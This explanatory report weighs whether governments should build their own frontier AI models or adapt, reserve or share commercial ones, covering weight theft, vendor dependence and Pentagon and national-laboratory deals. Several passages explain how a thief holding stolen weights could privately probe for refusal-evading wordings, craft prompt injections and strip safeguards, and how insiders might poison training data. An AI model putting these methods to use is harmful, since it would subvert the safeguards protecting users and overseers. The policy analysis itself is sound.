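# Government-built and government-exclusive frontier AI models as an alternative to shared commercial models

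## The problem of shared models and the four ways a government can obtain one

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Companies make almost all of them, and governments mostly use the same models as businesses and private citizens. For example, the US Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, runs GenAI.mil, a platform where staff can use versions of Google's Gemini, OpenAI's ChatGPT and SpaceXAI's Grok. Fortune (2026) reported that the department counted 1.7 million users at the end of August 2026, in a workforce of about 3 million.

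A government can instead have a model that outsiders cannot use, either by training one itself or by having a company reserve one for it. Arguments for this include control over the terms of use, independence from suppliers, and security against theft. The strength of the security argument depends on what a thief would steal.

### How a model is made

A modern AI model is a large network of simple processing units. The strength of each connection between units is a number called a weight. During training, a program feeds the model examples, measures its mistakes and adjusts the weights to reduce them. Nobody writes the rules by hand. The weights determine what the finished model can do and most of the ways it goes wrong. Anyone with a copy of them and enough computing power can run, study and alter the model.

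The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) divides model development into stages. The most resource-intensive is pretraining, in which developers train the model on billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures and other material to give it broad knowledge. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and produces a base model that is not yet suited to any particular job. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

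Developers then train the base model further. They may train it on narrower material, such as radiological images for a medical model, or reward it for good answers and penalise bad ones. This stage needs much less computing power than pretraining but much more human labour. Adaptation is further training of this kind that fits an existing model to one customer's work. Because it adjusts the model's existing weights, an adapted model keeps most of what its base model learned, including its faults.

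A model's lineage is the chain of training that connects it to the models it descends from. Suppose a company pretrains one base model, turns it into a public chatbot, and separately trains it on military logistics records for a defence ministry. The ministry's model and the chatbot are closely related, even if the ministry's copy never leaves a guarded building. A model can also descend from another without copying its weights. In distillation, developers train a "student" model on the answers of a stronger "teacher", and the student picks up much of the teacher's ability. Lineage is hard to trace from the outside, and Bengio and colleagues describe work on testing whether one model is a fine-tuned or distilled version of another.

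The last stage is running the model for users, which engineers call inference. By then the developer has added other software, such as a chat window, filters that block harmful requests, and tools for searching files or the web. GPT-5, for instance, is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with such software. A government edition of a commercial product may therefore differ from the public one in its weights, in the added software, or in both, and readers can't tell which from the word "custom" in an announcement.

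### What the thief of a public model gains

A company that sells access to a closed model keeps the weights on servers it controls. Customers send text and get text back. The company can watch the traffic, cut off suspicious accounts and fix a flaw for every user at once. An attacker who wants to learn how to fool the model has to experiment where the company can see.

An attacker who has a copy of the weights escapes all of this. The research organisation RAND (2024) called weights the "crown jewels" of an AI company because they concentrate the computing power, data and research that went into the model. A rival would need all three to reproduce the model, but a thief who has the weights needs only the architecture (the layout of the network) and enough computing power for inference. RAND estimated that inference cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments) for the models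 of 2024, and the thief may be able to work out the architecture from the weights.

If a public model and a government system use the same weights, anyone who steals the public model also has a close copy of the government's. The thief can query the copy in private as often as they like, searching for wordings that get past its refusals or kinds of malicious code it fails to notice. They can also develop prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in an email or web page that make a model reading it obey the attacker instead of its user. When an attack works on the copy, the thief can try it once on the real system, so the defenders see one odd message instead of the thousands they might otherwise have seen.

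Research on published models gives some support to this. Bengio and colleagues note that attackers may be able to use a model with downloadable weights to find weaknesses in similar closed models. Those weaknesses are harder to find through the closed model alone because its provider monitors and controls use. They add that developers who build on a downloadable model inherit its flaws. Neither point concerns a stolen model directly, but a stolen copy would resemble its target more closely than a merely similar model does. Attackers would also have plenty of flaws to look for. In AI companies' own tests of prompt injection, with ten attempts allowed per attack, success rates had fallen by August 2025 but remained fairly high.

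Stealing the public model's weights would not give a thief the government's files and conversations, provided that the company keeps them out of its training data. In *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026), OpenAI promised that data on the platform stays in the government environment and that it does not use this data to train public or commercial models. The thief would also lack the filters and permissions that surround the government's copy, and would still need a way to send it text. But the thief would learn how the system behaves. How much of that knowledge a separately trained model would deny them depends on how well attacks carry over from one model to another.

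It is hard to say how likely such a theft is. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes weights as priority targets for state intelligence services, and the experts interviewed for it consistently reported that foreign states were actively targeting American AI. Several of its authors work for a firm that sells security testing to AI companies, a conflict of interest the paper discloses. However, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND counted one case, arguably two, in which a leading model of its time got out permanently, but those models, from Meta and the French company Mistral, were leaked, not taken in a break-in. A frontier model's weights also run to terabytes, which makes a copy in transit easier to notice than a stolen document.

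Gekker and colleagues note that a compromise does limited damage when a model supports a single application, but a failure can spread through a whole organisation when the same model underlies software development, data analysis and decision support. GenAI.mil offers several companies' models side by side, which the Department of War calls a "multi-model ecosystem". This should reduce the danger somewhat, since a weakness in one company's model may not exist in another's, but it also gives an intelligence service more companies to steal from.

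### Four arrangements

In the simplest arrangement, the shared commercial model, a company trains one model and serves it to the public and to government customers from the same or nearly the same weights, though the government's copy may run on separate machines. Kelley (2026), in *OpenAI's advanced models have gone live for government use*, reported in August that agencies could use the GPT-5.6 models through ChatGPT Enterprise, a business product that had passed FedRAMP, the US government's security approval scheme for cloud services. It is less clear whether the military editions use the same weights. According to Lopez, in *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, GenAI.mil opened in December 2025 with a "special version" of Gemini, and OpenAI describes its contribution as a custom ChatGPT with safeguards "at the model and platform level". That could mean some change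 to the weights, but it doesn't indicate that OpenAI pretrained a separate model, and the War Department advertised ChatGPT Mil as a "familiar commercial experience" inside its own secure environment. For the theft problem, these editions are best treated as shared.

An adapted model is an existing model that someone has trained further for government work. It may start as a company's closed model, in which case the company normally does the training and keeps the weights, or as an open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) argues for the open-weight route. A government can download such a model and train it on classified data, on machines with no outside connection, without involving the vendor again. Nobody can then withdraw the model or change its terms of use. Grogan's essay is a polemic by a single author, and its larger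 claims about the AI industry go well beyond its evidence, but the procedure it describes is ordinary. One drawback is that adversaries can download the same base model. Advanced open-weight models also trail the leading closed ones, though by only several months, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

With a government-exclusive model, the weights exist only for government customers. Companies have sold something close to this. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* (2025) announced a set of models "built exclusively" for those customers, with access limited to people who work in classified environments. Anthropic did not say whether it had pretrained these models separately or started from a base that it also used for the public Claude. For someone worried about theft, this detail matters most, because a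 company can keep the final weights for one customer and still sell a similar model to everyone else. Such a model is both exclusive and adapted. The exclusive model has no closely related public model only if the company pretrains a second model from scratch, which means paying for pretraining twice.

A government-built model is one that a public body trains from scratch on computers the government controls. The government chooses the data, decides who may see the weights and can run the model wherever it likes, but it also has to find the chips, money and people. Official descriptions sometimes use the term more loosely. A laboratory that downloads an open-weight model and trains it further on its own scientific data has made an adapted model, even if that training took months.

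| Arrangement | Who trains it | Who holds the weights | Where it runs | Can outsiders get a close relative? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared commercial model | A company | The company | Commercial or government cloud, sometimes a classified one | Yes, the public product |
| Adapted model | A company or other developer makes the base; the company, a contractor or the government trains it further | The company if the base is closed; the government too if the base is open-weight | Government cloud or a classified network | Yes, the public product or the downloadable base |
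| Government-exclusive model from a company | A company, for government customers only | The company, the government or both, depending on the contract | Usually a classified network | Yes if the company also sells models from the same base; no if it pretrained separately |
| Government-built model | A public body, on computers the government controls | The government | Wherever the government chooses | No, unless the government publishes the weights |

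### Location, lineage and publication

The "where it runs" column shows where a model is hosted, which does not measure how separate the model is. A classified network is a government network that is cleared for secret data and has no connection to the public internet. Grogan gives the American examples SIPRNet and JWICS, which are physically and logically separate from the commercial internet. GenAI.mil is not a classified network. Its accreditation, Impact Level 5, covers sensitive but unclassified information, and Oliverio (2026) reported that the Pentagon is developing AI for classified networks and combat separately.

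Putting a model on a classified network protects the data that users type into it and makes that copy very hard to steal, but it does not change the weights. According to Grogan, Claude was running in the Secret and Top Secret regions of Amazon's cloud by November 2024, while the public used Claude over the internet. If the two versions shared a lineage, a thief had no reason to attack the classified cloud, because they could study the commercial version instead. An open-weight model on a classified network is the extreme case, because anyone can download its base model however secure the network is. Conversely, a ministry could commission a model with no public relatives but run it on a poorly defended server, where its separate lineage would not protect it for long.

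Even a model that a public body trains and owns outright becomes shared if that body posts the weights online, as some do. Two Swiss federal universities trained the language model Apertus on the national supercomputer and released it for anyone to use. Publishing a model lets outside researchers examine it, smaller organisations build on it, and users run it without sending their data to anyone. But if a ministry uses the model for sensitive work, an adversary can download the ministry's base model and study it for as long as it likes, just as it could with a stolen commercial model. A hosting site can take a model down, but, as Bengio and colleagues point out, nobody can recall the copies that people have already made.

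## The case for a model that the government builds itself

The simplest argument for a government-built model is that there is no related public model to steal, so a spy who wants to study it has to break into the government's own computers.

The best-known advocates of a national AI project expect foreign spies to steal the most advanced models from the companies that make them, and they doubt that companies should control such models at all.

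### Theft, command and secrecy

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, set out this view in June 2024 in *The Project*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He predicted "some form of government AGI project" in the United States by 2027 or 2028. AGI (artificial general intelligence) is AI that can do nearly all mental work as well as people can. Aschenbrenner offered this more as a forecast than a wish. He thought AI progress would alarm officials the way covid did in March 2020, and that the government would respond late, clumsily and on a huge scale. He expected a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site and Congress to spend trillions of dollars on chips and power.

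His main reason was espionage. He thought a private company probably could not protect its model weights if China's intelligence service made stealing them its top priority. Protecting them would mean vetting researchers, monitoring them constantly, making them work in rooms built for classified material, and guarding the data centres. He thought this required the government.

Aschenbrenner also objected to leaving such a system under the command of one company head, which he compared to giving Elon Musk the final say over the nuclear arsenal. He argued that courts, laws and norms such as officers refusing illegal orders have restrained governments for centuries, while the special governance structures of AI companies "collapsed the first time they were tested". He also thought a single project could be safer, because competing companies cannot easily slow down together, whereas a project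 with a clear lead could give up some of it to fix problems. He admitted that he was not confident a government project would do this competently, but he thought it a better bet than the companies.

In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) of the firm Gladstone AI tried to work out what a government project to build superintelligence would need. They spent a year interviewing more than 100 people, including AI researchers, former special forces operators and data centre builders, and concluded that China had "almost certainly" penetrated every leading American AI company. Because Chinese agencies spy on American companies and US agencies may not, they argued, Beijing may know more than Washington about a company's latest advances. They worried that China could copy a nearly finished system, sabotage the company that made it, and complete the work at home. They called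 for a new data centre designed for security from the start, and for operations to disrupt rival projects.

Harris and Harris's evidence on theft is hard to check. Company insiders told them that foreign states were regularly stealing model weights, but the insiders are anonymous and the published text has many blacked-out passages. No theft had been publicly confirmed by the end of 2025, but this does not disprove the claim, since neither the thief nor the company would have much reason to announce one. Harris and Harris also warned that a national project would inherit many of the same weaknesses. American data centres depend on Chinese-made components, and a government site would recruit from the same pool of researchers as the companies.

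Advocates also argue for secrecy because some abilities may be too dangerous to put in a product. Companies train their public models to refuse requests such as help with a cyberattack, but a military might want a model that gives that help to a few cleared users. If both versions are derived from the same model, a thief who gets the public one may be able to remove the refusals and recover much of the ability. Aschenbrenner expected the government to keep military uses of superintelligence for itself. Grogan predicts a permanent split between commercial AI and a classified track with abilities that outsiders cannot see or measure.

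A government can keep a dangerous ability out of public models if it comes from secret data, such as weapons test results, but not if it comes from general skill. A model that becomes very good at writing software also becomes good at finding flaws in it, and companies are improving that skill for commercial reasons. In that case, a secret model is useful only while it stays ahead of the public ones.

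### Classified data and a lasting supply

The US nuclear weapons laboratories make a narrower argument. Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore work for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for the country's nuclear warheads. In December 2025 they announced a prototype language model they had trained together. Siva Rajamanickam of Sandia, who led the project, told Sandia Lab News (*Three national security laboratories, one AI model*) that commercial models "often fall short" on questions relevant to NNSA's mission because neither closed nor open models have ever had access to the laboratories' specialised data. Si Hammond, who directs advanced computing in the NNSA office that funded the work, said the agency needs "an enduring capability to train, and consistently retrain" models on its classified datasets.

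The laboratories can't simply hand this data to a company. They don't share it easily even with one another, and in the pilot each laboratory kept its own data and exchanged only updated weights. Language models also sometimes memorise and repeat parts of their training data, and the team is still working on preventing this. Until someone solves the problem, a government has to guard a model trained on secret documents as closely as the documents themselves, and no vendor could put its weights into a public product.

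Rajamanickam's claim is plausible, because a better commercial model would reason better about weapons physics but would still lack the secret records. But Sandia Lab News is the laboratory's own newspaper, and its article gives no test scores and names no commercial models that did badly. It also doesn't compare training on the data with the cheaper method of letting a commercial model read the relevant documents while it answers. The officials quoted run the programme that would benefit from more money. Hammond's requirement is also weaker than a demand for a government-built model, because an adapted model could meet it if the agency did the further training inside its own facility.

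The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use is a recent example supporting the argument about supply. In February, during the dispute, Defense One (2026) reported that the Pentagon had two large language models on its classified networks, of which only Anthropic's Claude was a frontier model. Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, later said he was shocked to learn how much it relied on the company (Fortune, 2026). When the administration declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, the military was using Claude in operations in Iran. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, told Bloomberg that it would take more than a month even to start replacing it (*Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026).

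Because the government dropped the vendor in this case, the episode is better evidence of the drawbacks of relying on one supplier than of the risk that companies will switch off their models. The Pentagon responded by seeking more suppliers. Stanley spoke of bringing "multiple LLMs into the appropriate government-owned environments", and eWeek, in *Pentagon Seeks Anthropic Alternatives Amid $200M Contract Dispute*, named OpenAI's GPT and xAI's Grok as the candidates. Stanley was describing where the models would run, and did not say that the Pentagon would train one.

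The open-weight route that Grogan favours would protect a government from a vendor's insolvency as well as its policies, and it costs far less than training a new model. But the government owns only the version it has downloaded. If the developer stops publishing, that copy slowly goes out of date, and nobody inside the government knows how to make its successor. The best supply argument for a government-built model is therefore that an agency that has trained one large model has the people, computers and data to train another. This ability matches what Hammond asked for.

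### What the proposals would pay for

Politicians and think tanks often talk about a national AI project, but few of their plans would have the government train a frontier model. The most famous proposal came in November 2024 from the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. The first recommendation in its *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* was that Congress "establish and fund a Manhattan Project-like program" to race for AGI. The specific measures were more modest. Congress would give the executive branch authority and money for multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, and the defence secretary would give AI equipment a "DX rating", which moves government orders to the front of a supplier's queue. The commission did not say who would own the resulting system or hold its weights. The same day, a freelance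 journalist criticised the commission for relying on "threadbare evidence" in *An influential congressional commission is calling for a militarized race*. The Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, also invoked the Manhattan Project in its *Memorandum for President-Elect Trump's Transition Team*, which recommended "moonshot" programmes to drive AGI research.

Neither Aschenbrenner nor Harris and Harris settled the question of ownership either. Aschenbrenner imagined the companies merging more or less voluntarily into a joint venture with the government, or working for the Pentagon as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do, rather than being seized. He called this "unprecedentedly privatized" by the standards of nuclear weapons, because private firms may make parts for a bomb but may never possess a complete one. Harris and Harris saw no obvious answer to whether the government should nationalise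 the companies or contract with them. Depending on that choice, either plan could produce a government-built model or a company's model reserved for the government. Aschenbrenner also expected the companies to sell civilian versions once the danger had passed. If they made those from the project's own weights, a thief could again study public models closely related to the government's.

The Energy Department's plan came closest to government-built models. The department introduced FASST (Frontiers in Artificial Intelligence for Science, Security, and Technology) in *DOE Announces Roadmap for New Initiative for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), writing that the government "must develop capabilities for this key technology". It would prepare data from its laboratories for training, buy new supercomputers and train large models on them, some for open science and others for national security.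 According to Utility Dive, a bipartisan bill would have authorised $2.4 billion a year for five years, and the department promised "the world's most powerful integrated scientific AI systems". The models were meant for scientists and weapons designers, not as a general assistant to rival ChatGPT.

Most proposals of 2026 concern ownership or oversight. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the government own half of each large AI company, and President Trump was reportedly open to partial public ownership too (Lichtenberg, 2026, *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time*). Shares would bring the Treasury money and perhaps voting rights, but OpenAI would still sell the same models to everyone. A draft bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan would write into law the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office that deals with frontier models (Nextgov,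 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). Cybersecurity Dive reported that the bill would also set up government testing centres for AI security and order an audit of how well model weights are protected. An Atlantic Council (2026) commission called for closer partnership between government and companies.

In *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda*, the Federation of American Scientists proposed a national laboratory at the Commerce Department to test models and develop standards, but not to build a frontier model. It noted that researchers can evaluate existing models without the expense of building one.

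Opponents of public ownership have also criticised the idea of the state developing models. Adam Thierer, in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), argues that officials would end up replacing competition in determining which technical approaches are developed. *The government has no business in AI*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, predicts that politicians would attach conditions to a public data centre, such as union labour or American-made equipment, that would make it slower and more expensive to build than a private one. It adds that the model's designers would have to choose which sources to trust and which values to build in, and that these choices could change with the party in power. Both pieces are advocacy and argue from general experience of government, but the point about values applies to any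 model that civil servants train.

### Whether a crash project would invite sabotage

The most developed objection to a national project comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then headed the data company Scale AI. They argue that a government racing openly for superintelligence would signal to its rivals that it wants a lasting monopoly on power. China would then have to fear that the United States might succeed and dominate it, or might lose control of the AI and endanger everyone. Whichever it expected, China would do better to stop the project than to wait.

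A rival state would have several ways to sabotage the project. Spies could find out how it works, and then a bribed or blackmailed insider could tamper with the training data so that months of training produce a poor model. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to Stuxnet, the computer worm that covertly attacked Iran's uranium enrichment programme. Hackers could attack the cooling systems or a nearby power plant, and as a last resort a state could fire missiles at the data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues picture the American project as a desert compound visible to satellites, and point out that many of its best researchers would have to be Chinese nationals. Burying the computers would make construction take three to five times as long and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and a rival could still sabotage the site before it opened. They call the resulting standoff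 Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

The argument is aimed at a bid for superintelligence. It has little force against a model that helps maintain old warheads, or one that trails the commercial frontier, because neither would frighten a rival into an attack. It also applies to companies, since by the same reasoning a state will try to disable any project that it finds threatening enough, and the paper describes the big corporate efforts as "AI Manhattan Projects" already under way. A government project adds an openly declared national purpose and, if the government gathers the work in one place, a single target.

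Their historical evidence is also mixed. They mention that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, but it did not do so, and China tested a bomb in 1964. Stuxnet did happen, but its target was a much weaker state that could not easily retaliate.

Advocates of a government project anticipated some of the threat from rival countries. Aschenbrenner wanted the government to defend the data centres against attack. He also wanted it to offer other countries, including non-democracies, a deal: if they gave up their own projects, they would get a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise that superintelligence would not be used offensively against them. It is unclear why China would accept that promise from a country with a decisive lead. Harris and Harris proposed that the United States disrupt rival projects while protecting its own, much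 as Hendrycks and colleagues expect both sides to do.

### The Manhattan Project comparison

US Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2" in February 2025 (Gibbons 2026, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*). The comparison suggests that the state can gather the best scientists in secret, spend whatever it takes and produce a decisive weapon before anyone else. That approach worked in the 1940s under conditions that mostly no longer hold.

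At first the experts were in universities and had difficulty getting the government interested. After Albert Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt in 1939, officials set up a committee on uranium and, only after months of waiting, gave the physicist Enrico Fermi $6,000 for his research. Leo Szilard, who drafted the letter, believed that the government's slowness delayed the work by at least a year. The full effort began in December 1941. By then the government was effectively the only employer for this work, since nobody sold nuclear energy and no company was competing for the physicists, so in 1942 it could bring nearly all the expertise under its own direction.

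AI companies now employ the leading researchers and control the large training computers, and customers pay for the models they build. The Federation of American Scientists notes that new PhDs who join AI companies often earn twice the cap on most government salaries, and that senior researchers earn at least five times the cap. Some researchers take large pay cuts to work at universities, where they can publish freely, but a secret government project could not offer that freedom.

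At its peak the Manhattan Project took 0.4% of US national income in a year, equivalent to about $100 billion today according to *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence* in The New Atlantis. That is roughly the yearly investment promised for Stargate, a single private data centre programme. The atomic bomb could not have been built without public money, but frontier models already exist without it, so a government that builds its own is paying mostly for separation and control.

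A government today could also keep less secret than the wartime government, which hid the whole programme even from most of Congress and the vice president. It could hide its own weights and training methods, but anyone can use a commercial model and see roughly what the technology can do. Gibbons cites two scholars who argue that nuclear history has no parallel to the public release of such a general and improvable tool. Unlike a bomb design, which keeps working for decades, a model can fall behind its competitors within months, so a government developer would have to keep training new ones indefinitely.

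Nuclear weapons are also an awkward precedent for Aschenbrenner's argument about command, because in the United States the president alone can order their use. Gibbons sees this as a warning about any arrangement, public or private, that leaves enormous decisions to one person. Harris and Harris wanted a chain of command in which no single person or group could use superintelligence unchecked, a safeguard that American nuclear launch decisions lack.

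Another of Aschenbrenner's examples, the B-29 bomber, fits the present better. It cost more than the Manhattan Project. Boeing, an established aircraft company, developed it for the military and later drew on its bomber work for the 707 airliner. The government did not have to become an aircraft manufacturer to get a plane that the public could not buy.

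## The case for commercial models adapted or reserved for government

The Pentagon's technology officials favour having companies make the models while the government decides where they run and pays for a special version when it needs one. The B-29 bomber was produced under the same division of labour.

The best argument for commercial models is that the lead in AI changes hands too often for a buyer to commit to one developer. Emil Michael told reporters in September 2026 that the Pentagon would have been wrong to rely on a single model even without its dispute with Anthropic, because that model might have fallen behind. He added that the leader changes every month, "maybe every week" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Michael was talking about suppliers, but his point applies even more to a government-built model. A government can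 drop a supplier whose model disappoints, but if it had trained its own, it would be reluctant to abandon the staff and computers it had paid for.

Commercial models are also cheap for what they offer. In July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Even the full $800 million, which covered access to four companies' models, would be comparable to the cost of developing one leading model from scratch. However, these contracts paid for prototypes, and the prices of later agreements for classified networks are not public. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat who has criticised the military's use of AI, complained to the department that it had given "virtually no details" of those agreements (Warren 2026, *Letter to DoD re AI contracts*).

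The military has tried models of its own on a smaller scale. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, told a conference in September that about 80,000 people in the department were using generative AI when the second Trump administration began, with what he called "homebrew, bespoke models" from the Air Force Research Laboratory and elsewhere. Since then 1.7 million people have used GenAI.mil, and Harper reported that about 500,000 of them use it heavily (*GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*, 2026).

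Better models probably explain part of this growth, but Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also told every member of the department to log in. *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) described a pop-up on work computers reading "I want YOU to use AI". The growth shows that commercial products can reach a large workforce quickly, but it is weak evidence of how a well-funded government model would do.

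The break with Anthropic tested how easily the Pentagon could switch suppliers. OpenAI agreed in late February 2026 to put its models on the department's classified network, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s* (2026). On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with a larger group, including Google, SpaceX and Microsoft. *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) counted seven companies, and Warren's letter later listed eight. Michael said that about 90% of the classified work had moved to other models by 10 September, and that he expected the rest to follow by the end of the month.

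Half a year is a long time for a military at war to depend on a supplier it has blacklisted. But a government-built replacement would have needed the same installation and security work after training. Michael also said that troops using Maven, a military intelligence and targeting system made by the data analysis company Palantir, preferred the newer ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok much faster than either. He had an interest in the switch looking successful, and he gave no test results.

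### OpenAI's o3 on the Venado supercomputer

The simplest way for the government to bring a commercial model in-house is to install a copy on a government computer. In January 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that it would do this with OpenAI's latest "o-series" reasoning models, which work through a problem in intermediate steps before answering. The laboratory planned to run them on Venado, a supercomputer built in 2024, and then move the machine to a classified network.

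The move took place within months, and in August 2025 Los Alamos National Laboratory reported that Venado was running OpenAI's o3 on the classified network. Venado has 2,560 Nvidia "superchips", each pairing a general-purpose processor with one suited to AI, and was then the 19th-fastest supercomputer in the world. Researchers from the three nuclear weapons laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, share it. The laboratory's planned uses included studying how plutonium ages and safeguarding against biological threats.

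Unlike an ordinary subscription, this arrangement required putting a working copy of o3 on a government computer, because a machine on an isolated network cannot call OpenAI's servers. Los Alamos has not said who can read the weights, whether its staff may train them further, or what happens to the copy if the partnership ends.

Neither announcement mentions any change to the model. OpenAI also sold o3 to the public, so Venado appears to run a shared commercial model in an unusually secure place. That location protects the secret material weapons scientists give the model, but someone who stole o3 from OpenAI would still have much the same model.

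An isolated copy of a model also goes out of date. OpenAI can replace the model behind its public service overnight, but someone has to approve and install each new model on Venado. By August 2026, other federal agencies could use GPT-5.6 over the internet. If Venado still ran o3 then, its users were well behind the public, even though they had one of the world's fastest computers. Installing commercial models on government systems therefore preserves the advantage Michael described only if the government keeps installing new ones.

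It is also hard to judge how much o3 has helped. Los Alamos credited Venado with advances in materials science, disease research and power grid reliability during the machine's first year, but did not link them to o3. Outsiders cannot see the classified work, and the officials who praised the partnership in the announcements work for the laboratory, its parent agency, OpenAI and Nvidia.

Livermore has also arranged ordinary access to a commercial model. In July 2025 Anthropic said the laboratory would make Claude available to more than 10,000 scientists and other staff for research in areas including nuclear deterrence and materials science.

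### Editions that only the government can use

Companies also make editions of their public products for government customers. The differences they advertise are often in the surrounding software or the computers the models run on, and they disclose very little about the weights.

Claude Gov is the government edition with the clearest signs that the model itself was changed. When Anthropic announced the models in June 2025, it said they refuse less often when given classified material, understand intelligence and defence documents better, are more proficient in languages and dialects that matter to national security, and interpret cybersecurity data better. A source told Nextgov/FCW that the models can work in top secret environments (*Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus*, 2025).

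The change in refusals makes sense because a document marked secret may have been leaked if someone gives it to a public chatbot, whereas intelligence analysts handle such documents all day. Further training of an existing Claude model could produce all four improvements, and none obviously requires separate pretraining, but Anthropic has not confirmed this. It published no test scores, did not name the languages and did not describe the training data. It said that Claude Gov went through the same safety testing as its other models, but outsiders can't check how the company adjusted its tests for a model meant to refuse less.

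The Pentagon's ChatGPT Mil is harder to classify. A defence official told Nextgov/FCW that it was "engineered in a way to be separate from the commercial model" (*The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, 2026). This more likely refers to where the software runs and where the data goes than to a different model, because the official was explaining why sensitive information could not go into a commercial service and why the department had to build "a separate sort of environment".

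The other work officials described also concerns the environment, and none of it requires different weights. Work on the edition began in February 2026, and OpenAI expected to launch it in early July, but it didn't open until 31 August. A former defence official explained that preparing a model for GenAI.mil means finding computing power, keeping track of each user's permissions and assembling the data the model will use. The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs the military's networks, builds the environment. The National Security Agency (NSA) then looks for ways an attacker could get in or the model could get out.

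Even less is known about Grok for Government. The features Lopez listed from the official release include a choice between fast and expert modes, customisable workspaces and reusable "playbooks" that store an organisation's methods. These product features don't show whether SpaceXAI changed the model's weights.

A government edition can also have fewer features than the public one. One official who had access to GenAI.mil told Vincent, before the September migration was complete, that work taking four hours on government systems took 20 minutes at home with a paid Claude subscription. The official complained that GenAI.mil could not connect to an email inbox or other programs, and that it did not let users build agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. The complaint about agents conflicts with the Pentagon's claim in April that staff had already built 100,000 of them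 on the platform. The discrepancy may reflect differences in access, or in what people call an agent. One person's estimate is weak evidence, but the complaints are about software and permissions, which training a new model would not fix.

Contract documents are the best evidence of what the Pentagon wanted from the models themselves. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes more than 400 pages that the news site obtained through a freedom of information lawsuit. Language common to all four companies' contracts anticipates "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. The Pentagon could give the companies test questions based on military tasks, along with briefings on operations and threats. An amendment of 27 February allowed OpenAI to place its own engineers with military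 commands to help them use the system.

This shows a closer relationship than buying software off the shelf, and it could lead a company to train a military version. But "refinement" could equally mean that the company uses military feedback to improve the model it sells to everyone. The government redacted the descriptions of products it later added to the contracts, so the documents don't show which reading is correct.

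One disputed contract clause points more directly to a different model. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that an updated OpenAI contract included a request for a version with "minimal refusal rates". A separate document that both sides signed on 6 February indicates that OpenAI accepted the update. OpenAI said the text was an early Pentagon draft, that it had rejected the wording, and that the final contract does not contain it. A government lawyer told The Intercept that the disputed document was the signed contract, but withdrew the confirmation hours later.

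The Intercept also disclosed that it was suing OpenAI over copyright at the time. The evidence shows that the Pentagon wanted a ChatGPT that refused less, but not that it got one. Even a lower refusal rate would not prove that the weights had changed, since a company can also reduce refusals by changing the instructions and filters around the model.

### Models that companies release only to approved institutions

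A company can also withhold a model from the general public without reserving it for the government. It keeps the weights, chooses which organisations may use the model and monitors their use. Anthropic does this in Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to a powerful model to find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic has said it is extending the project to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries.

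Restricted release answers the argument that some abilities are too dangerous to put in a public product. The company can give defenders a head start, and the government does not need to train a model. Criminals cannot just open an account and experiment, and a company can investigate 150 organisations more thoroughly than millions of subscribers. A government can also push a company towards restriction, as the United States did with an export order in June 2026.

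But a restricted model is still a target for theft. Its weights stay with the company, where foreign spies already have reason to look. Every approved organisation also adds employees who could misuse their access or lose their passwords, although they normally cannot copy the weights. The restriction also tends to be temporary, because the company has a commercial reason to release the model, or a similar one, once it thinks the danger has fallen. A government that relied on such a model for secret work would be sharing the model with banks and software firms at first, and perhaps with everyone later.

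### Training a company's model on classified data

In March 2026 MIT Technology Review, citing an unnamed defence official, reported that the Pentagon was discussing a plan to let AI companies train military versions of their models on classified data. Models already ran on classified networks and could process secret documents that users gave them, but they were not trained on those documents. Training would put the content of intelligence reports and battlefield assessments into the models' weights.

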